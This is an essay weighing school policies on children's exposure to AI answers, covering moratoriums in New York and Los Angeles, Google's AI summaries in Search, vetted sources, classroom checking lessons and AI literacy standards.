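Blocking chatbots is fairly easy, but schools cannot turn off the AI in Google Search, as Common Sense Media points out. The Next Web says a school can block Google's site entirely, and quotes Amanda Bickerstaff of the training organisation AI for Education on how awkward that would be: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

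Read literally, New York's rule against products whose AI cannot be turned off would remove Google Search from its elementary and middle schools. The filter in Los Angeles blocks sites classed as AI tools, which may not include ordinary search engines. If so, pupils there could be unable to open Gemini but still see summaries written by a Google model when they search.

In November, Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Google would not allow schools to use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement. If Google keeps this requirement, the district will have to make an exception to its moratorium or stop using Google Search. It could switch to another search engine if it can find one that lets it turn off AI summaries.

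### Keeping young children on books and vetted databases

Based on its audit of Google's AI answers, Common Sense Media advises elementary schools to use vetted databases and books instead of Google Search. The best argument for this is that an adult can check a source once for all the children. A librarian who chooses a good children's encyclopedia spares hundreds of seven-year-olds a task many could not do. The children lose little, since the encyclopedia answers questions such as what plants need to make food. Controlled studies of lessons in judging sources have rarely included children under ten, so a school that relied on these lessons instead would be guessing that they work at that age.

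Vetted sources also contain mistakes. Some short biographies of Mary Anning in published books, for example, leave out her brother. But an editor can correct a book, and the whole class reads the same text.

Brookings's January 2026 report, *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, gives some support to waiting, and New York lists it among its resources for families. According to LAist, the report drew on interviews with students, teachers and administrators in 50 countries and concluded that the risks of AI in classrooms currently outweigh the benefits, and that it could "undermine children's foundational development." Interviews on that scale are a good way to find out what worries people, but they can't measure how much harm AI does or how much of that harm comes from fabricated answers. The conclusion is also about the present, so better products or teaching could change it.

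Sam Wineburg and Nadav Ziv agree with only part of this. They want schools to introduce AI slowly, but they oppose sheltering pupils from the open web. These views are consistent because pupils can usually investigate who is behind a website. Pupils could practise on websites before moving on to chatbot answers, which have no author.

The case for vetted sources depends on whether children who start checking claims late catch up with those who start early. If they do, a few years of using only books would not set them back in the long run. The zorpie experiments were too short to show whether this happens; a study would have to follow children for years. Schools also control only part of what children read. Most American 9- to 12-year-olds have used AI search summaries, so a child whose school allows only books may still be reading AI answers at home without being taught about them.

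### Teaching with the tools children already use

Those who would rather teach checking now argue mainly that children already use AI at home. Martin, the Ohio principal, told Jiang that nearly all his students can already reach AI on their phones. In his view, what matters is "who is learning to use AI." If so, banning AI on school devices stops only the use that teachers can see. The earlier rule in Los Angeles, which gave pupils access at 13 after some lessons, was a modest version of this approach.

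A teacher who watches pupils check an answer can also tell them immediately what they missed, feedback that a child alone with a phone seldom gets. Immediate feedback may be why students on the American summer course improved more at checking news answers than at checking references.

Shameka Joyner, an elementary-school principal in North Carolina, suggested to Jiang that access should depend on a pupil's cognitive ability and academic skills as well as age. The evidence on prior knowledge supports this, though a classroom in which some ten-year-olds may use a chatbot and others may not would be awkward to run.

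A school can ban pupils from using chatbots and still teach them to check a chatbot's answers. A teacher can print a mixture of true and false claims from a chatbot and have the class look them up in books, so no pupil needs an account. New York's moratorium covers software that pupils use, so a printed answer would presumably be allowed even in grade 3. However, pupils can't practise asking a follow-up question on paper, or deciding for themselves when an answer needs checking.

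This position depends on whether pupils who learn to check in class also check when nobody asks them to. Lessons in lateral reading have made high-school pupils better at judging websites in a test, but pupils taking a test know they are meant to judge the websites. If they check only in class, bringing chatbots into lessons could do some harm, because pupils may take the school's use of a tool as a sign that its answers are reliable.

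### Asking companies to change the product

The 12-year-old in the sea otter example needed several searches to trace one reference. She would have needed none if the chatbot had answered, "I don't know of an article on that." Such an answer would also help children whose schools never taught them to check, which is the strongest reason to put the burden on companies. Developers can clearly do more, since some leading models already guess far less often than others.

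If AI models declined to answer more often, they would invent fewer dates and books. Using better websites as sources would reduce errors that come from poor ones, but a model could still misreport a good source. An off switch wouldn't make answers more accurate, but it would let each school decide when its pupils meet AI answers, so it appeals to people who disagree about the right age. David Monahan of the child-safety group Fairplay told The Next Web that if Google won't disable AI features for students, schools should stop using its products altogether.

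Large districts have some power to make companies change their products. Education Week (2026) reports that some experts think bans can push companies to remove the most problematic features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, sees a good case for turning off the generative parts of school software, but would prefer that schools or communities decide rather than whole districts. New York used its power directly when it demanded that suppliers disable their AI. A company that sells a reading program would probably rather offer a version without AI than lose the country's largest district.

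Google is in a stronger position because schools find it hard to do without Search. In November, two months after the moratoriums, it announced that schools would have to accept AI as a condition of using Search, nearly the opposite of what Monahan wanted. This suggests that pressure from two districts may not be enough to move a company that schools depend on this much.

The case for abstention depends on whether children would accept "I don't know" or go to another chatbot for an answer. If they leave, the company whose chatbot abstains loses users and the children still read a fabricated answer. The case for an off switch for AI summaries depends on what children would read instead. Most of the children in Ofcom's interviews accepted ordinary search results without checking them either, so removing the summaries would spare them those errors but would not make them more careful.

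### What the standards ask of pupils

Curriculum standards are mostly based on the assumption that pupils will use AI and need to judge it. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools in May 2025, and planned the final version for 2026. The draft has 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. The most relevant is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised, or rejected." Another is deciding whether a task suits AI.

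The three verbs are well chosen. Given the made-up answer about Mercator's map, a pupil should accept the date of 1569, revise Antwerp to Duisburg, and reject "the first accurate world map" unless she can state what "accurate" means. A pupil who has only learned to be suspicious would fail, because accepting true statements is part of the competence. But the sentence gives no method for deciding. She could follow it by consulting a library's page about the map or by trusting her sense of what sounds right, and the second method would miss the Antwerp error.

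The OECD also plans to assess media and AI literacy as part of PISA 2029, its international tests of 15-year-olds. Pupils would work with online sources and AI tools in a simulated environment. Unlike live websites and chatbots, a simulation can give every pupil the same answers, and the testers know which ones are false. If the tasks also contain enough true answers, the OECD could measure whether pupils can tell true answers from false ones, and not only how much they doubt. The test can't measure what pupils do at home, and the results will come years after New York and Los Angeles have to decide what to do next.

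Finland's national core curriculum, which schools began using in 2016, includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret, produce and judge many kinds of text, as an aim in every subject from the first grade. Teachers can therefore have pupils question a chatbot's answer in history or biology, as they would any other text, without a separate AI course. However, the curriculum predates ChatGPT and was designed around texts written by people, and asking who wrote a text and why is not enough by itself to reveal that a chatbot has invented a date.

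In the United States, requirements vary by state. Mark Johnson of Code.org, a nonprofit that promotes computer science teaching, wants California to require proficiency in AI and computer science for graduation. LAist reports that Johnson found four states had adopted such requirements after publishing guidance on AI. Such a requirement makes it more likely that every pupil gets some teaching, but pupils could learn how models work without practising how to check a model's answers. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

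### The evidence available to those deciding

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stand to profit. Such studies may be hard to find because little of the research can test cause and effect. A Stanford University review, which Education Week covered in November 2026 in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers (about 3%) could do so. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

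Those results are more about over-reliance than false answers. They give some support to New York's reasoning, and they support its choice of pilot tools, most of which coach pupils or give them practice, but they don't show that a moratorium improves learning. With so little evidence either way, a one-year pause for young children is a defensible precaution, and so is a careful trial with older ones. Opening a chatbot to all ages by default is harder to defend, although schools that had kept Gemini off were not affected.

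New York could add to those 52 studies, but its current plans may not. The city is still developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, and any high school may apply. Schools that apply probably have more enthusiastic teachers than schools that don't, so simply comparing them would make the tools look better than they are. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them at random, then give pupils at the accepted and rejected schools the same mixture of true and false AI answers to judge.
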